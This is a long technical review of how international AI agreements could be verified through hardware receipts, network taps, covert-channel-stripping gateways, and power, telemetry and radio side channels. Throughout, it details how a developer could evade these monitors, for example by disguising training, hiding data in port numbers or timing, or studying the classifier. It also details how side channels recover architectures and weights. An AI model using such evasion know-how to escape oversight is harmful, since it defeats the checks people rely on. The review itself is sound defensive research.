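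Petrie and Aarne prefer a version in which all data must pass through the guarantee processor, so that its checks don't rely on data reported by the AI chip. They think the network card is a promising place for the processor because the card already handles traffic between machines and data centres can replace it without changing the AI chip. Ideally, the processor would be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100. It could then check random parts of the calculation as they happen.

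Each guarantee processor would issue signed "receipts" for its part of the work. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, a further receipt could give the total, and a final one could state only that the total was below a limit. The verifier would see only this last receipt.

The looped block should be fairly easy to detect with receipts. It doubles the computation for each token, so the total would be about twice what the declared architecture needs. The prover could claim to have trained on twice as many tokens, but receipts can also include hashes of the data, which would contradict that claim.

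The other rules in the running example are harder to verify. Petrie and colleagues believe that receipts could in principle show whether a developer used reinforcement learning. But to enforce a ban on graders that read the chain of thought, the guarantee processor would have to identify the grader's input among all the other data passing through the chip. If a program can't do this, a representative of the verifier would have to examine the detailed receipts in a controlled room, and the developer would lose some secrecy.

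Petrie and colleagues also haven't settled how to stop a prover from disguising extra computation as training data, though they expect this to be solvable. In the running example, the undeclared run is disguised this way. If the secret model also ran on chips with guarantee processors, the verifier could look for a gap between the chips' total capacity and the computation recorded in the receipts for all declared work.

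Using chips to block forbidden work raises political objections as well as technical ones. Under one version of the proposal, chips would stop working unless their owners installed updates every few months, and several states would have to approve any change to the rules. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a worldwide system could be abused. Chips set up only to verify claims would give governments less power over chip owners, and would be enough to check compliance with a list of permitted designs.

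Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% with strong political support. These figures are limits for designers to stay within.

### Trusting the chipmaker

Current attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how they handle their keys. If a Chinese inspector used it to check an American data centre, an American company would supply the hardware, the firmware and the list of correct measurements. Shavit suggests that a chipmaker and a prover could collude to produce firmware with a hidden way to turn off the logs.

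Outsiders can't currently rule this out by studying the design. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's patents and a presentation differ on which GPU processor produces the attestation report. They say the choice of processor makes no difference to the user, but a hostile state would want to know much more about the design before relying on the report.

Publishing the whole design of a leading GPU would reveal trade secrets. A guarantee processor is much simpler, and its makers could publish its design without revealing them. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device and accepting whatever at least two of them report.

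Google's OpenTitan project has produced an open security component, and Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to integrate another, called Caliptra. But publishing a design doesn't prevent someone from altering the chip during manufacturing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes are getting harder to find because chips are becoming more complex. This is another reason to keep the guarantee processor small and separate.

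### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne give the most detailed time estimate for building the guarantee processor into AI chips. They roughly estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI. Older chips would therefore stop being useful for frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work started in October 2026, that would be between mid-2030 and late 2034, or later if chip production grows more slowly than it has.

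O'Gara and colleagues say only that major chip changes could take several years to reach production. That is consistent with the design stage of the other estimate and doesn't include the time needed to replace older chips.

Both papers therefore favour devices that data centres can add to chips they already have. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Only such devices could have been ready close to 2027. They expected software that uses existing TEEs to be available sooner, but thought it probably would not be secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access to the machines.

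Companies want to protect their weights and data from theft, so commercial demand will fund some of the work. This demand has already contributed to encrypted connections between GPUs. Chipmakers have much less commercial reason to protect a chip against its own owner, so a government that wants this protection will probably have to require it or pay for it. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues suggested doing so through export rules, government purchasing and security standards for data centres, but noted that no standard yet existed for tamper protection suited to AI chips. In the meantime, verifiers could start with in-person inspections, which MIRI thinks governments could introduce almost immediately.

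## Recording the network traffic of a cluster

A verifier who doesn't trust the prover's chips can record what the chips send each other. A frontier model doesn't fit on one machine, so developers spread it over many machines, which have to exchange data at every training step. The 12-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would by itself fill the memory of 150 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each.

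The data that machines exchange depends on how the developer divides the work among them. Machines that hold different layers send activations, the values that one layer produces for the next, forward and later send gradients back. In other arrangements, chips add up their gradients or fetch weights from one another. O'Gara and colleagues call the fast connections that carry this traffic a key requirement for training leading models, and therefore an important point for verification.

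A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. On optical fibre, the tap can be a splitter, which is two strands of glass fused together so that part of the light goes down a second fibre. The splitter has no electronics to reprogram. A chip with forged firmware could sign a false report about itself, but training will fail unless it still sends the other chips the numbers they need.

### Where to put the taps

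Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, distinguishes three networks in an AI data centre, though some operators combine them.

| Network | Traffic | Estimated cost of taps, as a share of the data centre's cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontend (to the outside world) | Prompts, answers, training scripts, administrators' commands | About 0.01% |
| Storage | Training data, weights, checkpoints | 0.3–0.5% |
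| Compute (between chips) | Gradients, activations, weights | 0.2–1.5%, for random samples only |

Frontend taps are inexpensive because text takes up little space. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100-class chips serving a chatbot at full speed send out 0.77 gigabits per second. At that rate, 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second, while a single cable between racks can carry 400 or 800. The equipment would cost about $885,000 even with 100 times the expected frontend traffic, for a data centre worth around $9.3 billion.

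### Capture, sample and repeat

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a whole inspection system around frontend taps. It is a working draft, meant for two rival states that both want to look compliant. The system would work in five steps:

1. Taps hash all the traffic into and out of a group of machines. The verifier receives the hashes, and the prover keeps the data or enough information to regenerate them.
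2. The prover writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover brings the matching data, and the details needed to repeat the computation, into an air-gapped facility (one with no outside connection) at its own data centre.
4. At least three small clusters check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
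5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive the same short result, which may be no more than the list of hashes that passed.

Both sides have to trust Shavit's cluster, whereas here each side needs to trust only its own cluster. The GPUs in that cluster don't have to be trustworthy. A small, simple computer can give an ordinary GPU the inputs and withhold the recorded output, so that a compromised GPU can't return the right answer without calculating it.

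| Party | What it has to trust |
| --- | --- |
| Verifier | Its own tap processors and checking cluster |
| Prover | Its own checking cluster, and the devices it uses to filter signals to the verifier |
| Both | The splitters and one-way optical links, the guards and the wiring |

Physical security is the most demanding of these requirements. The verifier has to know that data leave the machines only through a tap, but servers can also leak data through radio, sound or their power lines. Cankaya wants to limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits per second because stopping them entirely is much harder. The checking facility needs stricter protection, since a few leaked bits about the prover's weights or customers could matter.

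The least developed part of the draft is its treatment of failed checks. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed. But a mismatch in the repeated computation could mean cheating, a wrong entry in the manifest, or one of the hardware errors that also occur in honest runs. Cankaya says the two sides need an agreed procedure for distinguishing these causes, but leaves its design open.

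### A gateway that removes hidden messages

A prover could also do forbidden work on monitored machines and hide the results in ordinary-looking traffic. For example, whoever opens a network connection picks a port number, and choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 sends one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, this could carry about 10 megabytes a day. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway to remove such hidden channels from frontend traffic.

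The gateway overwrites port numbers and other fields that the sender can set freely with random numbers, and translates replies back so that connections still work. Neither the prover nor the verifier can choose these numbers alone, because whoever chose them could hide a message in them. Each therefore commits to a number and then reveals it, and they combine the two to produce the random numbers. The gateway also holds packets (the small units in which networks send data) and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry much less information.

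The processor then hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes off-site to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover a copy of the hashes, which the prover compares with its own calculation to confirm that the processor sent nothing else. The processor might still signal to the verifier through the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, a device controlled by the prover receives the hashes and retransmits them, and another splitter lets the verifier check that this device did not change them.

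When the verifier challenges a hash, the prover looks up which requests produced those packets and supplies the requests to the checking facility. Group size matters because hashing every packet separately would give the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes a year from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, while checking a single hash of a whole month's traffic would take a month of computation. The contents of a very small group are also easy to guess, since a packet with one token in a standard wrapper has only about 200,000 possible values. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this.

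The prover in that example would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers. If the verifier can reproduce them only approximately, each token can hide about 0.1 bits. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full output could then smuggle out 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reproduction would prevent most of this leakage. A prover that faked the timing of hardware failures could send only about a kilobit a day. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar arrangement for encrypted traffic, in which the prover has to show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well, since better predictions leave less room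 for a hidden message.

Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues wrote their paper. Their Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the 100,000-GPU cluster, but other groups have built devices that clean up headers at 100 gigabits per second. The design also assumes a cluster that answers customers' requests.

### From inference to training

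A frontend record suits inference because it contains both the prompt and the answer, so the verifier can repeat one request without repeating the others. In pre-training, text goes in and the finished weights come out months later. To confirm how those weights were produced, the verifier would have to repeat months of training or go back to checking segments between checkpoints.

Cankaya says monitoring training requires either a perimeter as large as the whole cluster or taps on the storage and compute networks. Cankaya would therefore verify inference first and rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. That order makes sense for a rule about how people use AI models, but it leaves a rule about training methods almost unenforced until then, because a finished model contains no direct record of the input its grader received during training.

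Storage taps would already strengthen the re-running of segments. They would hash each checkpoint as the prover saved it, giving the verifier dated hashes from its own device, so the prover could no longer invent a training history after the run. The taps would also help to trace the training data. If the declared run used text that never entered through the frontend, that text must have been generated inside the data centre, and the verifier could ask which model wrote it. In the running example, this could expose the secret model, but only if the prover ran it in the same data centre, because text from an undeclared site would enter through the frontend like any other file.

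### What the messages show about a design

The size and timing of messages on the compute network depend on the model's architecture and how the prover has divided the model between machines. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much a verifier could learn from these messages, but arithmetic gives some idea.

Suppose the declared 60-layer model represents each token with 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, and the prover spreads the layers evenly over six racks. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each rack sends the next one 8,192 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 268 megabytes. A verifier who knows the length of the text and the number format can calculate the width of the layers from the size of the message.

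If the block that secretly runs four times is split across the third and fourth racks, the activations have to return to the third rack three times. Counting the backward pass, each of these racks sends seven messages per text to the other instead of the one the declared model would need, which would be easy to notice. However, the prover could put the whole block in one rack, so that the loop never crosses a tapped cable. The only sign would then be the extra time, which the prover could hide by giving that block more chips.

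Gradient messages reveal less about the loop, because each update needs one gradient per weight, however often the weight was used. The total size of the messages therefore shows the number of parameters but not the depth of the computation.

Reinforcement learning (RL) leaves a different pattern, at least when separate machines generate the answers. The training machines have to send those machines new weights regularly, and the answers come back. If the grader is a model on another machine, its input also crosses the network. For a 500-token answer, including 10,000 tokens of working would make that input 21 times as long. A prover could hide this difference by padding every message, so message sizes and timing are better for choosing what to inspect than for proving a violation.

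Proof has to come from the content of the messages. To check a sampled activation message, the checking facility loads the weights from that training step, as it would for a sampled proof, runs the declared text through the declared layers, and compares the result with the message. An exact match almost certainly means that this computation took place. A message from after the looped block would not match. The check needs a forward pass on only one text, whereas checking a summed gradient would require processing the whole batch, which may contain millions of tokens.

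The prover can't store all the compute traffic. Cankaya suggests that the taps could keep the sampled messages or, more speculatively, that the prover could regenerate them exactly.

To detect the forbidden grader, a program in the checking facility could search a sampled message for the chain of thought. This is probably the best use of taps for a rule about training methods, because the tap records the grader's actual input rather than the input specified in a template. This check doesn't work if the grader runs on the machine that generated the answer.

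### Traffic that never reaches a tap

Chips inside one machine or rack usually communicate over copper, which a glass splitter can't tap. The alternatives are to modify the switches or to add a device that reads and re-sends the signal. Both need the manufacturer's help, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before production could start.

These untapped areas are growing. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks connect their GPUs by copper, and Google can connect more than 9,000 TPU chips in a group before their traffic has to use the network between groups. Cankaya warns that an entire frontier run could finish inside such a group without sending any traffic through the taps on that network. The verifier would then have to rely on the frontend and storage taps.

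Encryption can also prevent a verifier from reading the recorded traffic. A tap can hash encrypted traffic, and the prover can hand over the keys later. But if the keys never leave a trusted execution environment, the prover may not have them. Chipmakers' efforts to protect data sent between GPUs could therefore make taps less useful, unless the chipmakers provide a way to release old keys.

Training across several data centres adds long-distance links that are hard to guard and carry a lot of traffic. Cankaya suggests treating each site as a separate unit and sampling the links between them at random.

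Verifiers who only want to stop training on chips meant for inference can more simply limit the speed of the connections. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference, and says that Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, built a prototype in 2026. A speed limit can't show which training method a permitted run used.

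### Prototypes

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* gives the most useful measurements so far. Amodo Design sent traffic over a 400-gigabit link and hashed it on a server with a 32-core processor. Two hash functions ran at nearly the full speed of the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none did with 64-byte packets. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a programmable network card, levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second when it used its built-in encryption hardware. A server for every cable would take up a lot of space, so Amodo Design plans to try reprogrammable chips, which could be much smaller.

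The two fast functions, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. The prover is supposed to recompute every hash, so it would need the key, but neither function is designed to stop someone who knows the key from making two messages with the same hash. The verifier could perhaps change the key often and release each old one after use, though this would delay the prover's check. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes, a size AI data centres often use for large transfers.

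On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo Design's later post, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. It also reports that the startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its failures and its successes.

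Much of the engineering remains to be done. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for such systems, Amodo Design listed 17 pieces of work needed for taps and recomputation and rated only four as active. The pilot covers one rack. Nobody seems to have published a test in which taps recorded a large training run and a verifier then checked the messages.

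## Power, memory and electromagnetic signatures

A network tap misses work that stays inside one rack, but every chip draws current when it computes. The current varies with the work, as do the chip's temperature, memory use and radio emissions. The chip reports some of these measurements itself, as telemetry. A verifier can take others from outside the chip through a side channel, which is a physical trace of the computation.

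Researchers have used power, memory and electromagnetic measurements to detect whether a chip is training and to infer the architecture of the model it is running. Recent work on AI agreements has mostly focused on detecting training, which doesn't show whether the model's design is permitted.

### How training affects a chip's power

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power as

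power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The overhead includes cooling and the power the chip draws when idle. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the supply voltage, the values the chip multiplies and how far it has to fetch them. On one older generation of chips, it ranged from 0.03 to 100 picojoules. The same power reading can therefore come from many low-energy operations or fewer high-energy ones.

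Training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because training adds a backward pass. But total energy use doesn't distinguish training from inference, because a chip could use the same amount by running inference on three times as much text.

The optimiser update is easier to recognise, because inference has nothing like it. With Adam, the chip reads each weight, its gradient and two running averages, then writes back the weight and the averages. At two bytes per number, that is 14 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. An H200 moves about 4.8 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so the update takes about 23 milliseconds. The arithmetic alone would take only a millisecond or two, so the chip spends most of the update waiting for memory, and its current drops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels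 for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this low-current interval distinguished training better than any other feature of its recordings.

### Readings from the chip itself

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a chip's own readings are enough to detect training. It uses nine readings from NVIDIA's management software: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic into and out of the chip. Taking these readings once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip, and they contain no weights or training data.

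Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of them disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The rest were other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a program that takes a vote among many decision trees. Its input was 166 statistics from each window of readings, including how regularly power and memory use rose and fell.

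A simpler test based on averages would have failed. In measurements on an H100, 101 of 286 set-ups that were not training had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. So the program needs to examine how the readings change over time.

With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not been trained on. It was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work even when its training data came only from other GPU models. However, it mistook other work for training in 3.1% of windows. If that rate held for 100,000 chips running only inference, about 3,100 would give a false alarm in each window. A verifier could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which would miss more training, or by waiting for repeated alarms from many chips.

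In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, then retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, they assumed that an evader could also study how the classifier worked. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would recognise an unanticipated family, they left out each family in turn, trained the classifier on the others and tested it on the missing one.

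| Kind of disguise | Detection rate without training on disguises | Detection rate after training on other disguises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory, or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
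| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The classifier's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises was 95.2% when the evader had no access to the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20 families. (Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy across all the runs.) The worst result, 42.6%, came from a disguise that mixed inference with LoRA fine-tuning. After training on examples of that disguise, the classifier caught every instance of it. A verifier using such a classifier therefore has good reason to keep it secret and to continue inventing new disguises.

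Disguised training was easier to detect on several chips than on one, because the prover also has to disguise the traffic between chips. This is encouraging for verifying frontier runs, but the largest test used eight GPUs in a single server.

The results also assume that the prover can't forge the readings, which would require tamper-proof telemetry. An outside meter would help. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings on a desktop computer with the power drawn at the wall socket. Wall power was 68 to 80 watts higher than the GPU's readings during ordinary AI and scientific work, and 180 to 230 watts higher under some of the disguises, because they kept the computer's main processor so busy.

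### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the cable that supplies an H200, instead of using the chip's own readings. The coil is a loop that senses changes in current through the magnetic field they produce. They took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 undisguised recordings covered 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

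A random forest distinguished training, inference and other workloads with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy was still about 95%, so a verifier could probably use a much simpler instrument.

They made another 680 recordings of training with four kinds of disguise: splitting up the optimiser update, throttling, mixing training with inference, and mixing LoRA with inference. These disguises cut training throughput by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. At a 69% loss, a run takes more than three times as long, or needs more than three times as many chips to finish on schedule.

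When trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth, the program caught at least 99% of recordings for every disguise except LoRA mixed with inference. It caught only 48–88% of those, because the optimiser update took up about 1% of each recording and barely changed the averages. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single brief dip in the current with the right mix of frequencies, which raised detection to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it caused some on recordings they hadn't used to set the threshold.

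LoRA is probably a poor way to pre-train a frontier model, since it leaves most of the weights unchanged. It might be more useful to a prover in reinforcement learning, where the changes to a model can be smaller. Reinforcement learning is also the stage with the forbidden grader in the running example.

All these recordings came from one H200 running the same task in a loop. The inference recordings also covered only prompt processing and left out text generation, which is a large part of a chatbot's workload.

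### Comparing the current with declared work

A classifier needs examples of forbidden work, including any disguises the verifier can think of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative that needs only examples of permitted work. The verifier records the chip's supply current while it runs the declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current departs from those recordings. To evade this check, a prover has to make training resemble the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

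The test used an H200 and a current probe for 23.4 hours, with a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The method had two stages:

1. A program learned what windows of declared work look like. It gives each new window a score that rises the less the window resembles the recordings.
2. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold, at the score that 5% of their windows exceed.

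The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training within declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, usually within about three seconds. The alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, so only 141 triggered a new alarm. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It raised none during the half-hour or so of text generation, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

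The main weakness is the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of both stages, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which a verifier would notice immediately. But when only the first stage lacked idle time, the idle recordings in the second stage raised the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also gave no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

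A prover could cause the same silent failure deliberately by training during the recordings. When training made up about 5% of the windows that set the threshold, the monitor completely missed the best-hidden run. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have concluded that it worked. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and test the monitor with hidden work that closely resembles the declared work. The recordings should also span several days, because a monitor that used one day's recordings as its reference flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

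An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. Non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors must investigate before concluding that a state has broken the rules.

The same recordings show how poorly a classifier may transfer to new conditions. Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to these recordings, using the same type of GPU and probe. One flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed the best-hidden training run entirely. A verifier could not have predicted from the original results which mistake each classifier would make.

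### One meter for a data centre

Installing and guarding a probe on every GPU would be a large job. A meter on the power supply to a rack or a whole building would be much simpler, though it would mix the signals from many chips.

Power measurements can help identify training because the many chips in a training run act together. They compute for part of each step, then exchange gradients, which takes less power. The total power therefore rises and falls with each step, roughly once a second. Inference servers handle requests that start and finish at different times, so their power usually varies less regularly.

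Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program to find this rhythm. The length of a step changes as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the program has to follow a moving frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of the variation at each frequency. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score, where

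score = average of [ln(power at the chosen frequency ÷ median power in the frame) − change in frequency ÷ 0.0625 Hz].

At a frequency with ten times the median power, the first term is ln 10, or about 2.3. Moving by 0.0625 Hz subtracts 1, so the program follows a strong rhythm that drifts but gains little by jumping between random fluctuations.

Kimpson and colleagues tested the program on simulated power readings. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of five-minute windows of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted widely. The detection rate of a standard test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

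They also simulated eight kinds of disguise. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid a large share of windows, up to 73% in its most effective form. But a frontier run lasts for weeks, so the verifier has many windows to examine. Over a single day, the program detected 87% of runs with that disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. Watching for longer wouldn't have helped it detect some of the remaining 13%.

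The disguise didn't slow the chips, but it made the model learn less from each token. In experiments with a model of 30 million weights, the most effective form required 93% more compute to reach the same loss, or 81% more after Kimpson and colleagues retuned the optimiser. Another form required 267% more, and within six hours the program had detected every run that used it. If the 93% figure held at frontier scale, hiding a $100 million run would cost another $93 million. That should deter most firms, but a state might pay it.

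These are predictions from a model of a data centre. Its training part uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and had no real readings to check it against. Other equipment with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms. For example, the power control on a single A100 varied at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, within the range the program searches. The greatest difficulty may be energy storage between the meter and the chips. It could smooth out the rhythm without slowing training, and a data centre might install it anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a second meter between the storage and the chips.

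### How much work energy accounting can miss

A verifier might instead compare a data centre's total energy use with the work the prover declared. In the running example, the looped block should make the chips use about twice as much energy on calculations as the declared architecture would.

This test works poorly because the energy per operation varies so much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden work an energy reading could leave unnoticed. As a share of the machine's capacity, the energy limit is

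h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + an allowance for overhead.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work could plausibly take between r_low and r_high joules per operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per operation at which the prover could run hidden work. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity and takes between 0.8 and 1.2 picojoules per operation, while hidden work takes 0.5. Leaving out the overhead, hidden work could use 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 40% of capacity. Because the verifier has to allow for an inefficient honest run, a prover that runs its declared work efficiently can use the energy it saves for hidden work.

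Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. This sets a second limit, and the lower of the two applies. Suppose declared 16-bit work takes half the time. An A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the prover could run as many 8-bit operations in the free half as 16-bit operations in the whole period.

Kimpson and colleagues estimated from measurements on A100s that hidden work could, at worst, equal 116% of declared capacity. A schedule they constructed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. With all the restrictions they considered, including the ability to re-run declared work at a known clock speed and voltage, the limit fell to 5.9%.

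In the running example, suppose the declared run uses 40% of the chips' capacity. The loop then adds another 40%, which power alone could not rule out in the worst case, but which would clearly exceed a limit of 5.9%. A verifier that can re-run the declared work would catch the loop anyway. Energy accounting is more useful for detecting a separate run on the same chips, which re-running would miss.

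Even the 5.9% limit could leave a lot of computation unaccounted for in a large data centre. If it applied to 100,000 H100s, the work of 5,900 chips could go unexplained. At full speed, those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days.

### Recovering an architecture

Most research on recovering architectures comes from computer security, where the person taking the measurements is trying to steal the model. Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable reveals the structure of a neural network, as Rahman and Tajdari recount. Security researchers have also recovered architectures from memory traffic and from the power and timing readings available to another program on the same computer.

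*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, extended this to radio signals at a distance. Parts of a GPU, such as the memory clock, constantly emit radio waves. When a model reads or writes memory, the strength of those waves changes, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio signal. Different layers use memory in different patterns, so a recording of the signal contains a trace of each layer, in the order the GPU ran them.

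Xiao and colleagues first trained their system, ModelSpy, on the memory activity of 2,300 networks, which a program on the GPU can record and label automatically. They then trained it on radio recordings of another 260 networks and tested it on 260 new ones, using five consumer graphics cards. The networks had between 2 and 152 layers and included image classifiers and transformers. The antenna was normally one metre away, and they report that the method works at up to six metres and through walls.

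ModelSpy identified the correct layer type for 97.6% of the recording time, compared with 87.1% for an earlier method adapted to the same signals. It also got 94.0% of layer settings, such as filter size, right. Measuring by time understates errors, though, because a wrong label on a very short layer hardly affects the score. The number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each list of layers is a better measure. It averaged 14% of the list's length overall, 9% for variants of the transformer BERT, and 20% for the 101-layer image classifier ResNet-101.

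If that accuracy carried over to a frontier model, it would be enough to tell the looped design's 120 layers from the declared 60. A radio recording reflects the layers the chip runs, so hiding the repetition in the code would make no difference. The recording might not show whether the model had 120 separate layers or reused some of them, but either would contradict the declaration.

Even the weights can be recovered, at least from a very small network. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe directly above the chip of an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. This let them extract weights from a network with two layers of 32 small filters each, because the chip's energy use depends slightly on the numbers it multiplies. In an exploratory experiment, they also recorded radio emissions from an RTX 4090 running a language model,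 and detected leakage 100 centimetres away, through glass. They examined how those emissions varied with the number of tokens and the batch size, among other things.

Results like these give provers a reason to refuse sensitive instruments. A probe sensitive enough to identify the architecture might also reveal the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite work that reconstructed users' text from the routing inside mixture-of-experts models. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings are much easier for a prover to accept, partly because they probably contain too little information to recover a detailed design.

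Performance counters, which record events inside the chip as it runs each small program, offer more detail. WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues (2026) designed for oversight, uses 24 of them to identify families of inference work. Rahman and Tajdari report that it is 87–93% accurate, but that collecting the counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A verifier could accept this delay for a short sample but not for a whole training run.

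### From detecting training to checking a design

The studies of hidden training used data-centre chips and tested attempts to disguise the training, but their programs identify only the type of work. Xiao and colleagues recovered individual layers, but only from inference on consumer cards whose owner wasn't running decoys. Horvath and colleagues also measured inference. None of these studies identified the architecture or the optimiser of a training run spread over many machines.

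Existing training detectors can't easily check a model's design, because their developers wanted them to work regardless of differences between models. Gargiulo and Kulp's program worked well on unfamiliar models because training one model resembled training another. A program that checks designs has to detect the differences that theirs ignores.

A frontier run would also be much harder to measure than a single card. Each chip holds only part of the model and often exchanges data while it computes. An antenna in the building would receive signals from thousands of similar chips at once. A probe on one chip's power cable would avoid most of that interference but would cover only that chip's share of the model.

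Still, a forbidden design should leave some physical traces. The looped block would make each step take about twice as long on the same chips with the same batch. During training, a chip normally stores each layer's output until the backward pass, so the block would also need more memory unless the prover recomputed those outputs. The choice of optimiser might also be visible. For each weight, the simplest optimiser reads the weight and its gradient and writes back the new weight, so it handles three numbers, while Adam handles seven. For the model with 8 billion weights, the simplest optimiser's update would take about 10 milliseconds, compared with 23 for Adam. These are rough calculations, and a prover could obscure the differences by changing the batch size or the division of work.

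The forbidden grader would be harder to identify. If it is a separate model on its own chips, it would take longer to read the chain of thought and the answer than the answer alone. Kimpson found that reading prompts and generating text load a GPU differently, so a probe measuring electrical current might detect the extra reading. It couldn't distinguish a chain of thought from a long set of permitted instructions.

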